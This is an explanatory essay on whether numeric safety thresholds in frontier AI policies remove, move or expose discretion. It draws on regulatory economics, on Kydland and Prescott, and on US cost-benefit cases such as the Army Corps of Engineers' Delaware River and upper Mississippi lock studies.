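# Do numeric safety thresholds remove discretion from AI deployment decisions?

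## What is a numeric safety threshold, and where does judgment enter it?

A numeric safety threshold is a rule that makes a decision about something dangerous depend on a measured number. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such rules for decades, but AI developers adopted thresholds only recently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first AI safety policy of this type in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to state the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

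Some developers, researchers and legislators want to use a score with a fixed cutoff to determine whether a company may train or release a powerful model. They hope this limit will withstand market or political pressure that might weaken a promise. How well it can do so depends on what goes into the rule.

### A gate and its eight choices

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals break into company networks. Before release, its testers run the model ten times on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. The model completes 14 steps on average. The developer's policy forbids release at an average of 16 or more, so the developer releases the model. The score and cutoff are only examples, but simulated networks of this kind exist, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats one with 32 steps as the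 best public stand-in for autonomous hacking ability.

The release decision in this story is a gate: a point beyond which a developer may not train, use or release a model until it meets a stated condition. The 14 is the score, S. The 16 is the cutoff, c, and a cutoff together with the action that crossing it requires makes a threshold. The rule fits on one line:

*release if S is below c*

Once S and c are known, there is nothing left to decide. But people had to produce both, and the rule doesn't specify why S is measured or who may override it. The rule depends on eight choices.

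| Choice | In the network example | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of concern | Criminal break-ins at companies | Sabotage of power grids |
| Quantity standing for the harm | Attack steps completed | Expected yearly damage in dollars |
| Test | One simulated network | Several networks with active defenders |
| Test conditions | Model works alone, ten runs | An expert works with it, a hundred runs |
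| Way of combining results | Average of the runs | Best run |
| Cutoff | 16 steps | 8 steps |
| Action required | No release | Release to vetted customers only |
| Who may make exceptions or change the rule | The chief executive | An outside board, or nobody |

The quantity, the test, its conditions and the way of combining results are measurement choices: someone makes them before any score exists.

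Published policies differ in which risks they set thresholds for. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic dropped that category from its policy in February 2026 but continued to test for it. No result on those tests can cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy, because the policy has none for cyberattacks.

Choosing the quantity is harder than it looks. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm as

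*E = N × P × h*

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. A count of attack steps bears on P and leaves N and h open. Even the damage total depends on the ledger. One estimate puts worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, while the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The FBI figure covers only what victims reported, so it serves as a lower bound. Still, a rule against raising damage by more than one per cent would allow $5 billion on the larger base and $166 million on the smaller.

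The quantity is also usually a difference from a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways to set that baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, which keeps the standard steady but puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. Or it can measure what the model adds to the tools people already have, but then each new model may add only a little while the total danger climbs, which the Forum calls "risk creep". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds the moving baseline common and argues that comparing a model with earlier AI systems, instead of with people working without AI, can make growing danger look like normal progress. The same paper says many thresholds don't specify whether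 the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Testers then have to decide, and their choice determines a good part of the score.

How a tester combines results can by itself decide whether a model passes. Suppose an attacker can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and that with the model's help each route works 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other. A tester could report 0.30 for each route, or report the chance that at least one works, which is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 0.51. If the cutoff is 0.4, the model passes when the routes are reported separately but fails when they are combined.

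Crossing a cutoff doesn't usually rule out release, either. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer then assesses whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that contains no number.

In June 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed them to relax protections if competitors did less. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep stronger protections than the competitor. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI itself assesses the risk.

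### What the numbers measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a short brief, sorts AI thresholds mainly by the thing they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but that number is a weak guide to danger because better algorithms let smaller models do more. The brief recommends using it as a first filter at best.

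A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and is the most common kind in company policies. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Capability is more directly related to harm than compute is, but a capability threshold may not reflect how people will use the model.

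A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sketch an AI counterpart in which a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Aircraft engineers can check such a limit against long records of component failures, but AI developers have no comparable record. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, to rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, and not to base a strict rule on a risk estimate alone.

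Developers can also set a threshold for how well a safeguard works. xAI, for example, sets a maximum share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that its model may answer.

A developer that moves from compute thresholds towards risk thresholds gets a more relevant number but has to use more judgment to produce it. Everyone accepts that the probability of catastrophe matters, but different teams can reach different estimates of it. People can agree on a FLOP count, though they may disagree about whether it matters.

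Most published AI thresholds have no number. Of the twelve policies that METR surveyed, only those of xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared company policies in November 2025 and also found the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly qualitative.

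The main exception is the automation of AI research, where a model might speed up the development of its successors. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to "double the rate of progress" and OpenAI's to a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold used the phrase "substantially accelerating" and gave no figure. Both numeric thresholds also had conditions that were not numeric. Anthropic's required it to be plausible that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and OpenAI's required the pace to be sustainable for "several months".

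### Discretion and capture

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law, wrote that a public officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. A rule that nobody enforces is not an effective limit. In short, discretion is freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. It differs from an override, which is a decision that departs from the result set by the score and cutoff. An override is an exercise of discretion only if the rules allow it.

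Davis wanted officials to lose only the discretion they did not need and to use the rest under rules, openness and review, up to what he called the optimum degree. The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, replied that Davis never explained how to find that optimum.

People who want fixed numbers usually fear regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its ...". The idea of capture is now associated with him, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper.

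One of Stigler's examples was a set of numeric limits. In the early 1930s every American state restricted the size and weight of trucks, which damaged roads and competed with railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, which could take the railway's business. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer and so less exposed to competition, and where roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. An inspector with a scale had little discretion under such a rule, but if Stigler was right, the railways had already influenced the legislators' choice of number.

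Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, would ask for more proof than an industry's gain from a rule. Someone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Stigler's correlations do not meet that standard by themselves. The Texas and Louisiana limits come closer, because it is hard to see why a second railway station would make a heavy truck more damaging to the road.

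Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened. This is the form to watch for in AI, where a company under pressure would want a higher cutoff or an easier test. But their definition concerns regulators, and AI companies set many of the thresholds themselves. Capture here therefore has to mean steering a public or safety decision away from its stated purpose and towards the interest of a company, industry or officeholder. This includes a company announcing a safety test and then shaping it so that its own model will pass.

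### Removing, moving and exposing discretion

People who argue about numeric thresholds often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a number removes discretion, that it moves discretion elsewhere, and that it makes discretion visible.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' policies, asks for numeric indicators tied to safeguards in advance, "allowing as little discretion as possible". If that works, two people who want opposite outcomes will have to reach the same decision about the same model. Reiss suspected that rules move discretion elsewhere. He thought that more detailed rules bring more discretion with them, and he criticised Davis for not treating this as a problem. He offered no measurements and called for research. He also guessed that openness protects people better than rules or review do, but that it may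 be the easiest protection to subvert, as when the real business of an open court takes place in the judge's chambers.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses the AI research threshold if a company's progress runs at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They apply this rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the pace was 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year, which comes from the slope between two older Claude models. If Mythos is instead compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before it and scored 152, the ratio is 3.29.

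Both results fall below five. With a cutoff of three, however, the choice of comparison model would have decided whether the threshold was crossed. The three-month condition removes that discretion by excluding Opus 4.6, so a company that disliked one answer could not switch to the other. But the three months are the paper's reading of OpenAI's "several months", and the five comes from OpenAI's "one fifth". Whoever chose the multiple had more influence on the result than anyone who later did the division. On the longer comparison, Mythos needed about 175 points to reach a ratio of five and about 157 to reach two. Two is the multiple in Anthropic's own policy, although Anthropic defines it over a year and adds the condition about automation.

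Because the paper publishes its inputs, a reader can change the baseline or the cutoff and see how the result changes. Anthropic calculated the index scores, however, using a different selection of tests from the public version of the index. Outsiders can redo the division, but they have to rely on the company whose model is being assessed for the 161 figure.

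## Why would a fixed number resist political pressure?

Suppose the developer with the network test gets a score of 17 from its next model, one step above its cutoff. Training the model cost a billion dollars, and a rival will release something similar next month. Several people at the company can think of reasons why 17 is close enough. The argument for a fixed number is that the company decided months earlier whether a 17 would be acceptable, before anyone knew which answer would be expensive. Economists, lawyers and historians have made versions of this argument that rest on different assumptions.

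### Committing before anyone knows the stakes

Economists long struggled to explain why a sensible policymaker should accept a rule. A policymaker with discretion could adopt any desirable policy, so discretion seemed to offer everything a rule did and more. This weakened the general argument for monetary rules until 1977, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948, but his argument depended on policymakers not knowing how large the effects of their policies would be or when they would arrive.

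Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker should follow a rule even if they understand the economy and want what the public wants. Choosing the best action at each moment produces a worse result than following a rule, because people plan around what they expect the policymaker to do later.

The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build the levees. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Each decision is right at the time, but the outcome is worse than an empty flood plain. A law against building there would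 prevent this outcome.

The same thing happens in their model of inflation. Unemployment, *u*, falls below its natural rate, *uₙ*, when inflation, *x*, turns out higher than the rate people expected, *xᵉ*:

*u = uₙ + λ(xᵉ − x)*

Kydland and Prescott leave the government's preferences general, but made-up figures can illustrate the problem. Let *uₙ* be 5 per cent and λ one half, and suppose the government tries to minimise *x² + u²*. If it promises zero inflation and people believe it, keeping the promise gives a loss of 25. Breaking the promise with 2 per cent inflation lowers unemployment to 4 per cent and the loss to 20, so the government breaks it. But the public can work this out too, and comes to expect inflation of 2.5 per cent, the only rate at which the government no longer gains by surprising them. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent and the loss is 31.25, compared with 25 for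 a government that had to keep inflation at zero.

The committee that awarded the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize thought that many policy decisions had this problem, including decisions about taxes. Decisions about releasing AI models can have it too. If investors and engineers expect a company to release whatever it finishes, they will pay for the training run first and leave the safeguards for later. Once the model exists, releasing it may look like the best option left. If they believed the company would keep to a cutoff, they would have a reason to start on the safeguards earlier.

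Kydland and Prescott, though, describe a government that has fixed goals and faces no lobbying, so their argument is not about political pressure. A company whose executives care more about revenue once a rival pulls ahead has a different problem, because its preferences have changed. A binding rule helps with that too, but it also binds an executive who has learned something important since the company adopted the rule.

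Neither problem requires a number. A ban on building in a flood plain doesn't contain one, though a patent lasts for a set number of years. The government sets that term before the invention exists, because people would soon invent less if it opened every successful invention to copying. In both cases, the protection comes from the difficulty of reversing the earlier decision, so a number helps only if it makes reversal harder.

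### Rules, standards and their costs

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow compared how much effort each takes to work out what the law should require. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this work once, in advance. Under a standard, each person has to work out what the law requires, and a court may have to do so again afterwards.

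In a simple version of this comparison, a rule costs *R* to set and *r* to apply each time, while a standard costs nothing to set and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper if the number of cases, *n*, is large enough:

*n > R / (s − r)*

If finding a good cutoff takes $20 million of research, and applying it to a model costs $1 million against $3 million for a full judgment under a standard, the rule pays for itself after ten models. Speed limits easily recover their cost because they apply to millions of drivers. Frontier AI models are few, and a new one may make last year's test useless. If that happens after four models, a standard would have cost the developer less. Microsoft makes a similar argument when it defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible, and on cost alone the argument is good.

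A rule also makes mistakes that a careful judge would avoid. The 16-step cutoff blocks a model that reaches step 16 on a network nobody uses any more, but allows one that only reaches step 15 and is dangerous in a way the network doesn't test.

A standard gives the regulated company more room to act strategically than a fixed number does. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk leaves much of the argument about what is sufficient until the model is ready. By then the company knows far better than any regulator what further safeguards would cost, and it has a reason to exaggerate that cost. A fixed cutoff doesn't depend on what the company says about its costs. So the case for numbers in AI has to rest mostly on resistance to pressure, because it can't rest on economy.

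### A breach that outsiders can see

If a company publishes a cutoff of 16 and a score of 17 and then releases the model, a journalist needs no expertise to report that the company exceeded its own cutoff. An employee who objects can point to the two numbers instead of relying on their own judgment against a manager's. Under a qualitative standard, both would have to argue with the company's engineers about what counts as sufficient, and they would probably lose.

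The company could raise the cutoff to 20 before the release. That change would be visible too, as long as the old policy is public, and the company would have to explain why it raised the cutoff in the same week its model scored 17.

People on opposite sides can also use the same number. Cost-benefit analysis compares a regulation's costs and benefits in money. Masur and Posner, two law professors, write that the best case for it is that its recommendations are politically neutral, since they draw on widely shared intuitions. But they make this point while criticising how American agencies calculated the social cost of carbon, the price put on the harm from emissions. Within two years, fourteen regulations had taken account of effects on the climate, and law reviews had not commented on them. Anyone could have read the totals, but it took specialists to find fault with the method, and they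 did so late.

Visibility protects the comparison between score and cutoff from political pressure much better than it protects the score itself. It also works only if someone who sees a breach can impose consequences for it, such as a court, a legislature, a large customer or the company's own staff.

### Control by an overseer

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of their economically significant regulations. They had to send each analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, and wait for its review before publishing the proposed regulation. The law professor Eric Posner explained in *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001) why a president would want this. Agencies know more about their subjects than the president does, and they can always give reasons for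 a regulation they like. When an agency has to put figures on the costs and benefits, it also has to reveal some of what it knows. *Benefit-Cost Analysis as a Check on Administrative Discretion* (2018) similarly treats the analysis as a test of whether an agency can demonstrate that it is acting in the public interest.

Livermore's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* (2014) argues that a standard method restricts the overseer as well as the agency, which most scholars have overlooked. OIRA has to put its objections in terms of costs and benefits. Once the two sides have settled a question of method, their busy officials dislike reopening it, so an agency that follows the settled method has what Livermore calls a safe harbor. He cites the phase-out of leaded petrol under Reagan, the best-known case in which analysis changed an administration's position and saved the rule that the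 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred.

A later EPA proposal on coal ash had less protection from political pressure because its result depended on a new question, whether strict regulation would put buyers off products made with recycled ash. The proposal had floundered by 2014, and Livermore suggests this may have been because the EPA lacked a substantial body of research to support its answer. Most AI tests are closer to the coal ash case than to the leaded petrol one, because developers and their critics have settled few questions of method and either side can dispute the method whenever it dislikes a result.

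Livermore adds that the method would impose no limit if it were infinitely flexible, and that agencies did more than OIRA to develop it. The EPA put considerable resources into estimating the value of reducing the risk of death, and such estimates can differ by a factor of ten. The EPA therefore helped build the method that OIRA uses to review it. This may have improved the method, since the EPA had far more economists than OIRA, but it also makes the method less independent of the agency it is used to check.

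An interest group may influence the president too, so presidential control doesn't guarantee protection from capture. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, nevertheless think that resistance to capture is the best justification for OIRA. They reject the two usual justifications, that it strengthens the president and that it restrains overeager agencies. They point to four features: OIRA deals with every kind of regulation, it brings several agencies into the discussion, it uses cost-benefit analysis, and its heads have traditionally had few ties to interest groups. In *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, they explain that an industry gains more from cultivating a specialised regulator it meets year after year than from cultivating an office that handles all the other industries too.

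Only one of those four features involves numbers. The other three concern who reads the agencies' proposals, and they would be useful even if agencies defended those proposals entirely in words.

Livermore and Revesz also see a serious flaw in OIRA's review, which covers what agencies do and almost never what they fail to do. An industry that wants no regulation can therefore get its way without any analysis reaching the office. They propose that OIRA review petitions for new regulations that agencies have refused or failed to act on. An AI developer can leave the same gap by setting no threshold for a hazard, as Anthropic did when it removed cyberattacks from its policy.

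Their case is mostly theoretical. Livermore reports a quantitative study by Steven Croley of OIRA's reviews from 1981 to 2000. Croley found that the office influenced many regulations, but he found no clear correlation between interest groups' influence and the outcomes. The office's role also changes over time. Revesz has since written about how it evolved under President Joe Biden, and Graham and Noe (2026) have replied.

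### Why weak officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public officials adopt numerical rules because they are under pressure from people who don't trust them, rather than because they are copying methods that succeeded in the natural sciences, as was commonly thought. Unelected officials fear accusations of bias, and they can't defend a decision by pointing to an election, as an elected leader can. A decision made by the numbers, Porter wrote, "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal".

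Porter called this mechanical objectivity, which means following a procedure instead of personal judgment so that strangers need not trust the person who applies it. He mainly compared the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had rivals inside the government, with the more secure state engineers of France. Actuaries and accountants in Victorian England saw official attempts to standardise their methods as a threat to their expertise, and fought them off. High-energy physicists, who know one another's work, rely less on such procedures than economists or psychologists do.

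If Porter is right, people adopt a number because of political pressure and will keep to it for as long as they need it for protection. An official with powerful critics loses a good defence by departing from the rule, while one whom everyone trusts or nobody can punish loses very little. AI companies write their own policies and mostly answer to nobody for them, so we would expect those policies to contain few numbers. METR's survey is consistent with this, although the poor state of the tests would explain the scarcity just as well. We would also expect companies to adopt numbers after a scandal or under threat of legislation, and to loosen them once the threat has passed.

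A fixed number may protect an official from political pressure even if it only appears impersonal. Someone who wants a different result then has a reason to leave the cutoff, which everyone is watching, unchanged and to change the method of counting instead.

Porter's account also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If officials adopt numbers where they face the most pressure, agencies with numerical rules will show more signs of political interference than agencies without them, even if the rules help. A fair comparison would follow the same agency, or similar decisions, before and after officials adopted the number.

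### The argument applied to AI

Koessler and colleagues make several of these arguments for AI risk thresholds. A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risks are acceptable, so it should say beforehand what level of risk it will accept. A threshold also connects the risk estimate to a decision, which makes it harder for a company to commission an estimate and then ignore it.

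Their other reasons are specific to risk. A limit on harm addresses what society cares about, whereas a limit on compute or capability may restrict harmless models. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger and neglect a larger one. And it leaves developers free to find better safeguards, because it doesn't prescribe any.

They weigh this against the difficulty of estimating the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has more uses than anyone can foresee, so a regulator has to decide which harms to count.

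Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and other industries don't agree on the answer. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one chance in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country. A company that wanted a lenient number could find a respectable precedent.

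The strongest objection to the political argument is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. If honest experts could put a risk anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, a company can choose the figure it needs, and the formal procedure gives that figure what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also divide the estimate among several assessors so that no single one controls the total. One would estimate how much the model helps someone think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the material, and others would take the later steps up to release.

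These difficulties explain their advice to use risk thresholds mainly for setting capability thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model could lead to harm and works out the capability level at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the release decision depends on tests of the model, whose results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. The developer still has some incentive to skew the risk estimate, but less than before, because the estimate's effect on any one release is less obvious.

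Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold without determining it. If the estimate suggests that a capability threshold allows too much risk, a company might still keep the threshold because the capability is very useful or because it has good reasons to doubt the estimate. When a company applies a risk threshold directly to a release, they suggest that crossing it might oblige the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. They expect companies to weigh other considerations too, such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Companies surely do decide this way, but a competitor's release date is exactly the kind of pressure that a fixed number ought to keep out. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now because they think a strict rule based on a bad estimate would be worse,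 and they would give risk thresholds more weight if the estimates improved.

### Conditions that evidence can test

Each argument for numbers holds only under certain conditions, and each condition can fail in a way that somebody could observe.

| Argument | Conditions | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The cutoff exists before anyone knows the score, and changing it is costly | The cutoff moves when a score comes near it |
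| Rules over standards | A measurable quantity tracks the harm, and many similar cases come up | The test goes out of date after a few models |
| Visibility | Outsiders can check the score, and someone can penalise a breach | Everyone sees the breach and nothing happens |
| Control by an overseer | The measurer has no stake in the result, or the overseer can redo the measurement by a settled method | Scores gather on the convenient side of the cutoff |
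| Porter's account | The people who use the number need it for protection | The number disappears when its users' critics lose power |

Some of these conditions are hard to meet together. A cutoff that is hard to change restrains an executive who is tempted to loosen it, but it also stays in force after the test behind it has become useless. Developers therefore need some procedure for changing the cutoff, and that procedure is also open to pressure. It would help if a company could revise its cutoff at any time but apply the new one only to models it had not yet begun to train. The revision would then come before anyone knew how those models scored, as the commitment argument requires.

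Finding a tester with no stake in the score is harder. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a low score. An outside tester has less to gain but depends on the developer for access to the model, and a developer that dislikes the results can be slower to grant it next time.

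## Did cost-benefit numbers constrain American regulators?

Federal officials in the United States have had to compare benefits with costs for flood works since 1936 and for major regulations since 1981, so they have had decades to learn how to comply with these requirements and how to get around them. The agency that wanted a decision usually also calculated the number that would justify it.

### How the test works and what force it has

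An analyst estimates a proposal's benefits and costs for each year, puts them in dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Later years count for less:

*net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ*

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar is worth for each year of waiting. The net benefit is the score, and the usual cutoff is zero. Engineers often state the same test as a ratio of benefits to costs, with a cutoff of one.

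Many benefits have no market price, including the largest one, longer life. Analysts price it from what people pay to reduce small risks. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a Resources for the Future report, gives an example in which people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together, 100,000 of them would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

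The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood works if their benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded their estimated costs, but Congress let the agencies that built the works decide how to count both. In 1981 President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 extended the test to regulations, whose benefits had to outweigh their costs wherever the law allowed. In 1993 President Clinton replaced it with Executive Order 12866, which requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs and allows for effects that agencies can't quantify. Under the newer order, an agency may adopt a regulation whose quantified costs exceed its quantified benefits if it can explain what the figures leave out. OIRA enforces the order, and nobody can sue an agency for breaking it. The method for counting benefits and costs is in Circular A-4, a manual that OIRA's parent, the Office of Management and Budget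 (OMB), issued in 2003.

Some laws forbid regulators from basing a rule on cost-benefit numbers. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. The EPA still calculates them. When it tightened the standard for fine particles, or soot, in 2024, it announced that each dollar spent could bring as much as $77 in health benefits, but it could not legally base the standard on that figure. Under President Trump the EPA asked a federal appeals court to void the standard, arguing among other things that its previous leaders had ignored costs. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

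### A builder that scored its own projects

The Army Corps of Engineers builds locks, dams and shipping channels, and it also calculates whether each one is worth building. This is self-scoring, in which the party being judged produces its own score.

In 1992 the Army Corps of Engineers recommended deepening about 100 miles of the Delaware River's shipping channel from 40 to 45 feet, mainly so that tankers could carry more crude oil to refineries near Philadelphia. In 1998 the Corps updated its estimates to $40.1 million a year in benefits and $28.8 million in costs, a ratio of 1.39. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to reproduce the calculation. In *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002), GAO found credible support for benefits of only $13.3 million a year, which gives a ratio of 0.46 using the Corps's cost figure.

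| What the Corps did | Effect of correcting it on yearly benefits |
|---|---|
| Applied a fast early growth rate for oil imports, and other rates, to the wrong years | −$4.4 million |
| Made a computer error that it could not explain | −$4.7 million |
| Counted time saved on unloading at both ends of the voyage | −$2.6 million |
| Credited savings to ships that, in its own model, would not need a deeper channel | −$3.0 million |
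| Used old figures for how fast tankers unload | −$3.2 million |
| Relied on forecasts of oil imports that proved too high | −$3.5 million |
| Added up dollars of different years | +$0.9 million |

The Corps had also discounted coal benefits at 8.75 per cent and crude oil benefits at 7.625 per cent. It had assumed that ships from Australia and Europe both travelled 3,600 nautical miles, although the route from Australia through the Panama Canal is about 10,000 nautical miles.

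GAO did not accuse anyone of cheating. But honest mistakes should sometimes lower the estimated benefits, and nearly all of these raised them. Officials at the district, division and headquarters had reviewed the study and missed the major flaws, perhaps because they expected the project to pass and didn't look very hard for reasons it shouldn't.

The Corps suspended part of its work on the project and redid the analysis. In December 2002 it announced a return of $1.18 for every dollar spent, a figure an outside panel had reviewed, according to Marine Link's *Delaware River Main Channel Deepening Project Justified* (2002). In 2010 GAO found that the new analysis had addressed many of the earlier problems, but that shipping had changed since. The Corps agreed to reassess and continued the project in the meantime, according to WHYY's *GAO to Army Corps* (2010). The audit therefore delayed the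 Corps somewhat and lowered its claimed return substantially, but the Corps's own benefit-cost ratio never fell below one.

Army Corps of Engineers officers deliberately changed the numbers in a study of locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. The Corps was studying whether to spend about $1 billion lengthening seven locks so that long strings of barges could pass through without splitting up. Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, led the economic work from 1993. According to Big River Magazine, the Corps removed him in 1998, after his group had found that the costs far outweighed the benefits. Much of the dispute concerned one setting in the Corps's model, for how readily shippers would stop using barges as barges became more expensive. If shippers have few alternatives, delays at the locks cost them more, and longer locks are worth more.

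Sweeney took his evidence to a federal office for whistleblowers in February 2000. That November the Army's inspector general confirmed that top officials had manipulated the analysis, and found "strong indications" of a wider bias towards large construction projects, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000). News On 6's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* reported that the officers had ordered the changes to reverse the study's preliminary result, knowing they were mathematically flawed. The Army disciplined three commanders in 2001, according to *Corps Violates Its Own Rules on Mississippi Study*, a statement from PEER, a campaign group that handled Sweeney's disclosure.

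The officers would have had no reason to risk their careers over the cutoff if it had been a formality. They could not easily send Congress a project that failed its own test, so they changed the test. The number also made the abuse provable, because Sweeney could point to particular values and the people who had ordered them.

The project outlived the scandal, and the Corps proposed a larger plan costing $5.3 billion. MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006) reported that John Paul Woodley, the civilian in charge of the Corps, called its cost-benefit analysis "uncertain" and "inconsistent", and that some independent economists projected a return as low as five cents on the dollar. Congress authorised new locks in 2007. The cost-benefit test it had created restricted the Corps's recommendations but not Congress itself.

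The lapses went beyond these two cases. GAO later examined four Corps studies, including the Delaware study, and concluded that they "understated costs and overstated benefits", according to FreightWaves' *GAO slaps Corps of Engineers for faulty planning study actions*.

### The choice of discount rate

An agency can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis without altering any data. Suppose a regulation costs $10 million now and brings a single benefit of $100 million in 50 years.

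| Discount rate | Value today of $100 million in 50 years | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100 / 1.07⁵⁰ = $3.4 million | −$6.6 million |
| 3% | 100 / 1.03⁵⁰ = $22.8 million | +$12.8 million |
| 2% | 100 / 1.02⁵⁰ = $37.2 million | +$27.2 million |

The regulation passes the cost-benefit test at any discount rate below about 4.7 per cent. The choice of rate therefore decides the outcome, even if everyone agrees on what the regulation will cost and achieve.

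Circular A-4 of 2003 asked agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption, which economists estimated from the return on government bonds after inflation. The higher rate reflects what private investment earns before tax. If a regulation's benefits exceeded its costs at only one of the two rates, the agency could choose which result to emphasise.

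In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3 and 7 per cent discount rates with a default of 2 per cent. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it mostly repeated the 2003 method with newer data, and its two changes to the data both raised the estimate. Lower interest rates therefore explain the fall from 3 to 2 per cent. The administration chose to drop the 7 per cent rate, which helped regulations with distant benefits. The new rate applied to proposals from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 manual (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

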